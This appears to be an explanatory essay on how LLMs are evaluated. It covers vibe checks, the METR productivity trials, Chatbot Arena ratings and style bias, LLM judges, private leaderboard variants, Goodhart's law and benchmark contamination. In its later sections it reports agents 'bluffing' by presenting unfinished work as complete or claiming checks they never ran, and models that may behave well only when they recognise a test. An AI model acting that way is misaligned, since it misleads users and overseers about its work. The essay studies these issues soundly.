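| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
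| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Both models solved about 94% of the original problems, so the judges were mostly comparing style. GPT-5.1 tended to give short, direct answers, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. The judges, who took a beginner's point of view throughout, preferred GPT-OSS-20B on the bare benchmark prompts. When the prompt asked for an explanation, GPT-5.1 provided one and the judges preferred it instead. A developer who used only the bare prompts to find out what beginners like would have picked GPT-OSS-20B.

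The size of the change is much less certain. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, competed and served as a judge. When the researchers excluded judges that were also competing, the beginner's figure still rose from 0.07 to 0.72. But when Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, the figure rose only from 0.04 to 0.40, so GPT-5.1 still lost most of the comparisons. In a contest between two sizes of Qwen3, the beginner's figure was 0.54 with or without personalisation.

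The researchers also asked six graduate students to judge 32 pairs of answers. On original prompts, the students agreed with the model judges 89% of the time, though the researchers had chosen pairs on which the model judges largely agreed with each other. On personalised prompts, the students agreed with the model judges 50% of the time and with one another 40% of the time, no better than chance. The personalised comparison used eight pairs, and the students found the long answers exhausting to compare. Itzhak and colleagues call it inconclusive and accept that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own biases. The way people ask could plausibly change which model they prefer, but nobody has shown that real beginners would prefer GPT-5.1.

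### Vibe checks in product teams

To find out how companies evaluate products built on LLMs, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their products included a tool that writes up clinical conversations, a generator of maths stories for pupils and a chatbot for employees' questions. The researchers grouped what they heard into ten practices:

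| Purpose | Practice | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out evaluations | Vibe checks | 12 |
| | User feedback | 17 |
| | Work with subject experts, including red teaming | 15 |
| | Automated tests | 13 |
| Designing evaluations | Turning broad qualities into criteria | 14 |
| | Choosing metrics | 14 |
| | Making improvised methods reusable | 11 |
| Organising the work | Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
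| | Recording and sharing methods | 6 |
| | Arguing for time and money | 10 |

Vibe checks usually come first. One software engineer called them "irreplaceable", but only three people could explain at all clearly what they do during one. A data scientist described prompting a model by hand to get a feel for it, then generating many more responses with different settings for users to rate. Someone working on an educational product turns what they like and dislike in the outputs into written criteria. In these cases the vibe check helps the team decide what to measure.

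One designer building a creative writing assistant was unusually systematic. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each reply sounded like a real person, and entered scores in a huge spreadsheet to see which prompt did best. She still described the result as "based on vibes", because the scores depended entirely on her own judgement of the dialogue.

Teams often can't turn what they learn into a fix. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and found it in 17 of the 19 interviews. In one case, a young Black woman told a team that its chatbot seemed patronising, which the team hadn't noticed. The team accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the whole structure of the conversation.

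Scores can be just as hard to act on. Another practitioner asked colleagues what they would do if their chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how far its answers are based on the customer's documents. The best answer she got was to watch for trends. A poor score may come from the model, the prompt, the search for relevant documents or a combination of these. The researchers advise teams to change one thing at a time and record the effect, and to decide in advance what they could adjust for each likely failure.

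Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement may be a necessary adaptation to LLMs. Earlier researchers treated heavy reliance on manual testing as a problem that better metrics should solve. Van der Maden and colleagues give four reasons for their view. General-purpose models don't fit any one product exactly. Outputs vary from run to run, and people legitimately disagree about which are good. Familiar metrics don't track users' experience in open-ended conversations. New evaluation tools take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

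The argument about disagreement is the most convincing, since a metric can't identify the right answer when there isn't one. But a team could respond by having fifty users rate responses on written criteria, rather than relying on one designer's impression. The time it takes to learn new tools explains why busy teams rely on vibe checks, but it would matter less if they had more time. The interviews record only what people say they do, and can't show whether teams that do more vibe checks build better products.

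The findings may not hold for the laboratories that train the models, because most of the people interviewed build on other companies' models and can't retrain them. A laboratory can change the training and has far more data and staff for testing. OpenAI has used expert testers for vibe checks, though it had other methods available.

### When an impression is good evidence

The best argument for vibe checks is that people can notice faults nobody thought to test for, such as a patronising tone. One clear example also shows that a fault exists, even if the tester tried only three prompts.

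Failing to find a fault is much weaker evidence than finding one. A tester who tries 20 typical prompts has about a 67% chance of missing a serious mistake that occurs in 2% of replies (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had this fault, seeing no mistake in those 20 replies should lower that estimate only to 40%. A tester would need about 149 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

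A good tester, however, chooses prompts that are likely to expose mistakes. If the mistake occurs in 30% of conversations in which the user argues back, a tester who tries five such conversations has only a 17% chance of missing it (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The value of a short vibe check therefore depends heavily on whether the tester knows which prompts to try and what to look for.

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that such knowledge is trustworthy under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. People's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide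 to whether it is right.

One of their examples is nurses who care for premature babies and can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests confirm it. The nurses at first couldn't say how they knew, but researchers later identified the cues they were using. So a practitioner's struggle to describe a vibe check isn't in itself a reason to dismiss it. However, the nurses could check their judgments, because they soon found out whether a baby was ill.

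Testers of LLMs get feedback like this on only some questions. A programmer who runs a model's code soon learns whether it works, and after hundreds of attempts may have a good sense of which requests the model is likely to get wrong. For tone, a tester's own reaction is evidence, but only about people like the tester. One practitioner recalled watching a voice assistant respond unexpectedly. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted. When a model advises someone about resigning from a job, the tester rarely finds out what happened to that person, so they could learn little even from a hundred such conversations. A tester who has learned that one model's hesitant answers are usually wrong may also be misled by its successor, because new models can break old patterns.

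Paul Meehl, who helped develop the idea of construct validity, raised a more general objection to expert judgement in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as success in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in almost every study, often with less information. One advantage of a formula is its consistency, since people often give different answers for the same case.

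Testers' observations can still be useful, even though this is a good reason to distrust an overall verdict on a model. Meehl distinguished collecting evidence from combining it, and a formula can combine human ratings. The designer with the spreadsheet partly did this when she marked replies separately and then compared the marks. Meehl also accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, a formula might predict from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but it is probably wrong if they have just broken a leg. A tester who finds that a model with excellent scores talks down to users has a similar reason to overrule the scores.

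Researchers could check the formulas Meehl reviewed against what happened, but developers can't yet do that for a benchmark of good advice. His review therefore doesn't show that benchmarks are better than testers.

### Developers who felt faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR compared people's impressions of AI tools with a direct measurement. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

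Choosing the tasks before randomising them solved a problem with earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can increase both without getting more work done. METR's measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

estimated with an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. A negative value means that AI saved time.

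Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

These developers had far more evidence than someone who tries 20 prompts, because they knew the code, did real work and recorded their own hours. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They got quick feedback on whether the code worked and almost none on whether AI had saved them time. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, there was little reason to trust their sense of speed, however skilled they were.

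The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the 95% range runs from 2% to 39%. The slowdown may also be specific to experts working on large, mature projects. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed, but they warn that the result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given a complex task. It estimated that AI features made them about 21% faster, also with a wide margin of error.

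Newer tools have probably changed the result. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial. Those 10 took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more), so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

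METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20 hours. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. To explore how much the missing tasks and developers might matter, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses assumptions that deliberately favour high speedups, and arrives at a speedup of about 20%.

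So the developers' impressions of AI had begun to determine which tasks METR could measure. Those impressions may be more accurate than in early 2025, and METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now than they did then. But METR can't tell from the follow-up how much faster, because the data is missing the tasks on which people expect AI to help most.

Speed may also be the wrong measure if AI changes which tasks people take on. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they were creating with AI. They reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard might never have built one by hand, so there is no slower version to time it against. Someone would have to judge the dashboard's value, and METR's first trial is a good reason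 not to rely only on the judgment of the person who built it.

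## Turning impressions into numbers

Vibe checks are hard to combine because everyone tries different things and describes them differently. The most popular solution is to ask people only which of two answers they prefer.

### Voting between two answers

The research group LMSYS launched the website Chatbot Arena in 2023, and a company called Arena (formerly LMArena) now runs it. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the names and picks new models for the next vote. Visitors can also choose which models to compare, but those votes don't count because the visitors know the names. Arena claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking.

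Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. For publication, Arena converts them to ratings R on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

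P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's ranking code, includes sample ratings from votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1061. The gap is 63 points, and 10^(−63/400) is about 0.70, so the formula gives Pro an expected win rate of 1/1.70, or 59%, which means people would prefer Flash's answer in about two of every five comparisons.

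The ratings also have margins of error, about 6 points either way for these two models. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on how many other models' margins lie entirely above or below its own. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth in the sample, but its true rank among the ten models could have been anywhere from second to ninth.

A vote records which answer someone preferred, but not why or how strongly. The rating reduces all of a model's votes to one number. Two models with equal ratings may be almost indistinguishable, or half the voters may strongly prefer each. The formula also assumes that if A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C by the same odds, A should beat C by 4 to 1. This allows Arena to rank models that have rarely been compared directly, but real voters could prefer C to A, perhaps because those two models are compared on different kinds of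 prompt. Separate rankings by subject recover some of this detail. In November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added eight rankings for occupations and one for the most expert 5.5% of prompts.

### How length and tone sway votes

Voters tend to prefer long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking based on a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

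Long answers might win because better models write them. To separate the two, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄))

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. The four differences are in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS divides each difference by the total, (a − b)/(a + b), so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, but answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. It then puts all four on a common scale. LMSYS estimates the γs and βs together, so each β estimates how the model would do against rivals that wrote in the same style.

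Length mattered far more than formatting. Its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, or two-thirds of the gap between the first and tenth models in the 2025 sample.

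Adjusting the rankings for style moved some models a long way. Scale AI's adjustment also accounts for how long an answer took to load.

| Ranking | Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Scale AI, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
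| | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |

People preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they take the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time lowers the rank of models that reason at length before they reply.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended LMSYS's adjustment to cover emoji and tone, which a Gemini model classified for each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them. In a regression that also included length, formatting and which model was answering, tone had a much smaller weight than length (0.029 for a very positive tone, against 0.238), and emoji had almost none. With the new adjustment,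 Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell. Meta had customised the Llama model to appeal to voters, according to a statement from Arena quoted by Willison (2025).

Style adjustment can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression may then attribute to length a preference that was due to the reasoning. Only an experiment that varies length while keeping the content the same could separate the two effects. Arena returned to unadjusted ratings for its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style influenced votes differently there than in other tasks.

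The regression can only correct for things somebody has thought to measure. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. It then found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each of these effects.

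### Finding the differences people notice

LMSYS chose its style features by hand, but Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) tried to discover such features automatically in *VibeCheck*. They wanted to know why Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did about as well on Chatbot Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which beat it on traditional benchmarks. They define a "vibe" as any perceptible way two texts can differ, such as in formality or friendliness.

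VibeCheck works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes differences between the models. The system keeps those that come up most often.
2. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, act as judges. For each prompt and each proposed difference, they decide whether one answer has more of the quality or the two are about equal. They see each pair in both orders, and a judge whose decision depends on the order counts as having seen no difference.
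3. The system drops a difference if the judges rarely agree on it or if it hardly separates the two models.
4. It uses the remaining differences to guess which model wrote each answer and which answer people preferred.
5. GPT-4o looks at the answers whose author the system guessed wrongly and proposes further differences.

VibeCheck measures how well a difference separates the models by averaging scores of 1, 0 and −1 over all the prompts. If Llama's answer is funnier on 40 prompts out of 100, its rival's is funnier on 10 and the rest are equal, humour scores (40 − 10)/100, or 0.3. VibeCheck discards any difference that scores below 0.05.

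It measures agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It requires a kappa of at least 0.2, which is a lenient threshold. On the ten main differences between Llama and its rivals, kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. The judges agreed least about which answer used more personal pronouns, even though a short program could have counted them exactly.

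After three rounds, the ten differences predicted which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy and which answer people preferred with 61% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Llama was funnier, used more formatting, gave more examples and said less about ethics, and voters tended to like all four traits. This may help explain Llama's popularity, though most of what decides an individual vote is still unknown.

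Dunlap and colleagues also had GPT-4o list ten common differences without seeing any answers. This list identified an answer's author only 72% of the time, but it predicted people's preferences 61% of the time, the same as VibeCheck. Discovering Llama's distinctive traits therefore made it easier to recognise, but no easier to predict whether people would like it.

Preferences also depended on the task. Responses with humour and emotional language tended to win on writing prompts but lose on science, mathematics and coding prompts, where careful reasoning mattered most. Using a single weight for humour across all prompts would partly cancel out these opposite preferences.

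In VibeCheck's mathematics test, Dunlap and colleagues took problems that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had both solved, and predicted which model's explanation would win. Their predictions were 73% accurate, slightly worse than always guessing GPT-4o, which won 76% of the comparisons. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the winners, again with no human votes, so GPT-4o was partly judging its own explanations.

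In another test, Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with ten differences that 200 people had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of them, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. The researchers think this is probably because GPT-4o, which VibeCheck used to find the differences, has the same weakness.

### LLM judges with written criteria

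Developers often know in advance what they want an answer to contain. They can write it down as a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have an LLM judge check each response against it. For the user who wants to resign tomorrow, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Points out the risk of leaving without another job | 3 |
| Asks about savings or takes them into account | 2 |
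| Keeps to its view if the user argues without giving new reasons | 3 |
| Leaves the decision to the user | 2 |

The judge reads the conversation and decides whether the response meets each criterion. A program then divides the weight of the criteria the response meets by the total weight. A response that does everything except hold its position scores 7 out of 10. Unlike a vote, this score comes with reasons, and a developer can apply the same rubric to thousands of conversations overnight. But the judge will not mark a response down for being patronising unless the rubric includes that.

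Developers need to check whether the judge applies the criteria as a person would. Simple agreement can be misleading when most responses are fine. Suppose a person and a judge each find 10 bad responses out of 100, but only 4 of them are the same. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 88%, which sounds high. Two graders who each flagged 10 responses at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with this chance level p_e:

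κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

The judge has missed six of the ten responses that the person considered bad.

Agreement also varies with the question. The graduate students in Itzhak and colleagues' study often disagreed with the model judges about personalised prompts, but disagreed with each other at least as often. When people disagree that much, a judge can't match all of them, and low agreement may mean the criterion is vague.

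*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) uses AI scoring, checked against human judges, to rate 24 leading models on 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and scheming, across 904 scenarios. It finds that models which do well on one kind of behaviour tend to do well on others. This could be because good behaviour has a common source, or because the scorer forms a favourable overall impression of some models and marks them up on everything. Checking the scores against human judges' would not reveal this bias if the judges formed the same impression.

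LLM judges also favour their own responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer them 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the same model as judge would choose it in 68%. VibeCheck shows each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove the bias, because the judge may recognise or simply like its own style wherever the answer appears. OpenAI asks the same judge several times when it grades compliance with its Model Spec, which averages out the judge's inconsistency but not its preferences. Using judges from several companies should help more, as long as they don't share those preferences.

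A rubric can also measure the wrong thing. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents based on people's sessions, including whether users approve of the result and whether the agent responds well to correction. The correction score counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none got no credit. According to its changelog, Arena changed the definition in September to assess every turn.

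The following month, Arena replaced its fixed rules for detecting failed computer commands with an LLM judge. The rules had counted some successful tests and empty search results as failures, and had missed some real errors. The judge can take into account what each command was for, which a simple rule can't do. An LLM judge may well be the best available way to detect these failures, since its verdict depends much more on what happened than on anyone's preferences.

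### Why a million votes can be wrong

Collecting more votes reduces the margin of error, from about 22 rating points with 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models to less than 1 point with a million. But it would not reduce a 43-point advantage for longer answers.

Suppose people vote on two replies to the user who wants to resign, one that warmly agrees and one that explains the risks. The second is better advice for this user, but 52% of voters prefer the first. If 100 people vote independently, the first reply has a 62% chance of winning a majority, and with 10,000 voters the chance is over 99.99%. Adding voters makes the wrong result almost certain, and the small margin of error makes it look trustworthy. The same happens when one LLM judge grades a million responses.

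Averaging people's judgments reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share. A developer who knows about a shared error can try to adjust for it, as Arena does for response length. But how often a model agrees with users who are wrong is much harder to measure than length, because someone has to know when the user is wrong.

A defender of voting can reply that pleasing users is part of what developers want. OpenAI's training signals, for example, include whether users like an answer. On this view, if people want longer answers, longer answers are better for them, and their preference is not a bias. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation. Developers might reasonably use an unadjusted rating to estimate which model people prefer, or an adjusted one to estimate which they would prefer if both wrote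 in the same style.

This reply is convincing on matters of taste. Someone who asks for a funny story is the best judge of whether it is funny, and can tell immediately. If users find bullet points easier to read, a model that uses them well deserves the credit, and style adjustment takes some of that credit away. (Nobody could say the same of the advantage of appearing on the left.)

Even on matters of taste, the voters have to resemble the developer's intended users. Scale AI's users have a median age of 31, and 57% have an advanced or professional degree. A company making a tutor for schoolchildren would learn little about its users' tastes from their votes, however many there were.

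The reply fails when users lack the information they need to judge an answer. They may like an answer because they wrongly believe it is true. Arena seems to accept this, since in July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines people's preferences with factual accuracy. It has also found agents that present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent is likely to click "approve". In October 2026, Arena published an "Alignment Index" based on 90,000 agent sessions, and reported that even leading models sometimes claim to have run checks they didn't.

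One could defend the reply by appealing to what users would prefer if they knew all the facts. Someone who voted for the flattering answer might vote differently after three months without a salary. Developers could then keep treating preference as the target, but they would have to replace the immediate vote between two answers with a later one, or tell people about an answer's errors before they vote.

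Better-informed users still wouldn't speak for everyone a model affects. The Arena voters in the VibeCheck study tended to prefer answers that said less about ethics. Many may have disliked being lectured, which is a fair complaint about tone. But when someone asks for help deceiving a business partner, only the person asking gets to vote on the answer.

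## What happens when developers optimise for tests and impressions

Developers use scores and votes to decide which version of a model to release and what to train next. This can make a previously reliable proxy unreliable. Suppose 30 companies each build a model without looking at a particular test, and the models that score highest on it are also the ones people find most useful. If a company then starts keeping whatever changes raise its model's score, which engineers call hill-climbing, it produces models unlike the original 30, and the correlation between score and usefulness among those 30 is not evidence about the new models. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that hill-climbing is easy but knowing what to hill-climb is hard.

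This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People more often quote a simpler version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) uses both versions to introduce its study of Chatbot Arena, the website that ranks models by visitors' votes.

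Optimising for a measure can make it fail in different ways. A developer who picks the highest of many scores tends to pick one that was too high by luck. Training for a score can change a model so much that a higher score no longer goes with better behaviour. Someone who knows how a test works can deliberately raise the score without improving the model. These problems can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others.

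### Picking the luckiest of ten

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all equally good, and measures each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 rating points. It publishes the highest rating. On average, that rating exceeds the true one by

σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws m is 1.54, so the best variant looks about 15 points better than it is. With two variants the excess is about 6 points, with 27 it is 20, and with 50 it is 22. Each of the ten measurements was fair, and the bias comes entirely from choosing among them.

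Real variants are seldom equally good. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the measured ratings is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The winner then appears to be about 22 points better than the average variant, and on average half of that lead is real. Choosing by score still gets the developer a better model, but the developer should expect the winner to score about 11 points lower on fresh data, because its luck won't carry over.

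### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found that companies could do this on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Companies could enter several unreleased variants under false names, see how each one did, and publish only the score of the one they chose. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

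How much a company gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two different results. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 variants, while its detailed account reports about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rightly objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The simulated variants also differed in skill, so part of the gain came from finding a better model.

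LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. The formula above gives a similar figure. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. This advantage is modest but enough to move a model past close rivals.

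Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but the criticism stands, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of roughly 10, as in the example of the ten variants.

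The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answers that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large companies test more because they build more models. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which the paper acknowledges competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

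Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and letting each company test perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena planned a different rule for developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It would mark their model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. If 2,000 older votes still counted towards the rating, the new votes would halve the error due to luck. Neither remedy would stop a company from using private tests to learn what voters like.

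### When voters and users want different things

A higher rating can be accurate and still be a bad sign. Suppose an answer that is x hundred words long has a usefulness of 6x − x². Voters reward usefulness but also add two points for every hundred words, so their score is 8x − x².

| Length of answer | Usefulness | Voters' score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 7 |
| 200 words | 8 | 12 |
| 300 words | 9 | 15 |
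| 400 words | 8 | 16 |
| 500 words | 5 | 15 |

If existing models write between 100 and 300 words, usefulness and votes rise together, and anyone checking the vote ranking would find that it matches usefulness. A developer who trains for votes will end up with 400-word answers, which are less useful than 300-word ones. New votes would confirm the higher score, because it wasn't due to chance.

Tests of conduct have the same weakness. Training on a test that contains only opening messages about resigning may produce a model that mentions the risks once and then agrees with everything the user says. This could happen even if, before such training, the models that scored well also stood firm when users argued. The training could also reward a model for behaving well only when it recognises a test.

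All of this can happen without bad intentions, but deliberate gaming is worse because people who game a test search for its weaknesses, whereas developers doing ordinary training find them only by accident. A test maker can tolerate a flaw that rarely affects honest entrants' results, but not if someone is looking for it.

Llama 4 shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart from outside. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. The likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which those users didn't have.

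The public ranking misled people about the model they could use, whatever Meta's motive, though there is nothing wrong with making a model pleasant to talk to. Selecting the best of 27 private variants may have raised the score further, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much. By LMArena's estimate, luck alone would have added only a few points, so most of any large advantage must have come from the customisation or from real quality.

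Some experienced users had noticed mismatches before. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former engineer at OpenAI and Tesla, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model ranked far above the second-best model but did worse when he used it. Claude 3.5 ranked much lower but struck him as among the best for day-to-day work. His impressions could have been wrong, or his work may have differed from what Arena's visitors ask for, but his experience fits a ranking that rewards something other than usefulness in his kind of work.

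### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a score even if nobody is trying to. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and people discuss benchmark questions online. If a model has memorised a share c of the answers and gets a share a of the other questions right, its score is

S = c + (1 − c)a

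A model that would otherwise get 60% of a test right scores 64% if it has memorised a tenth of the answers, and 80% if it has memorised half.

Searching the training data for test questions and removing them doesn't always stop a model from learning about the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, summarises research on why. A search for identical wording misses paraphrases, and a model can learn from a dataset derived from the benchmark even if it contains none of the original sentences. Information about a test can also reach a model when its developers repeatedly check their progress on the same supposedly unseen questions and keep the changes that help, which is another case of lucky selection.

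Developers have made their searches more thorough in response. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The comparison looks for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks that mean the same thing. It uses the full text of each task because a summary could hide an overlap. This kind of check covers only the new tasks, not the underlying model's pre-training data.

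Singh and colleagues studied a borderline case, in which the training data came from the same source as the test but was meant to exclude the test itself. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, changing only how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the same site. GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. As an unrelated comparison, they also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

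| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled without any improvement in general knowledge. This may be partly because people repeatedly submit the same prompts to Arena. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

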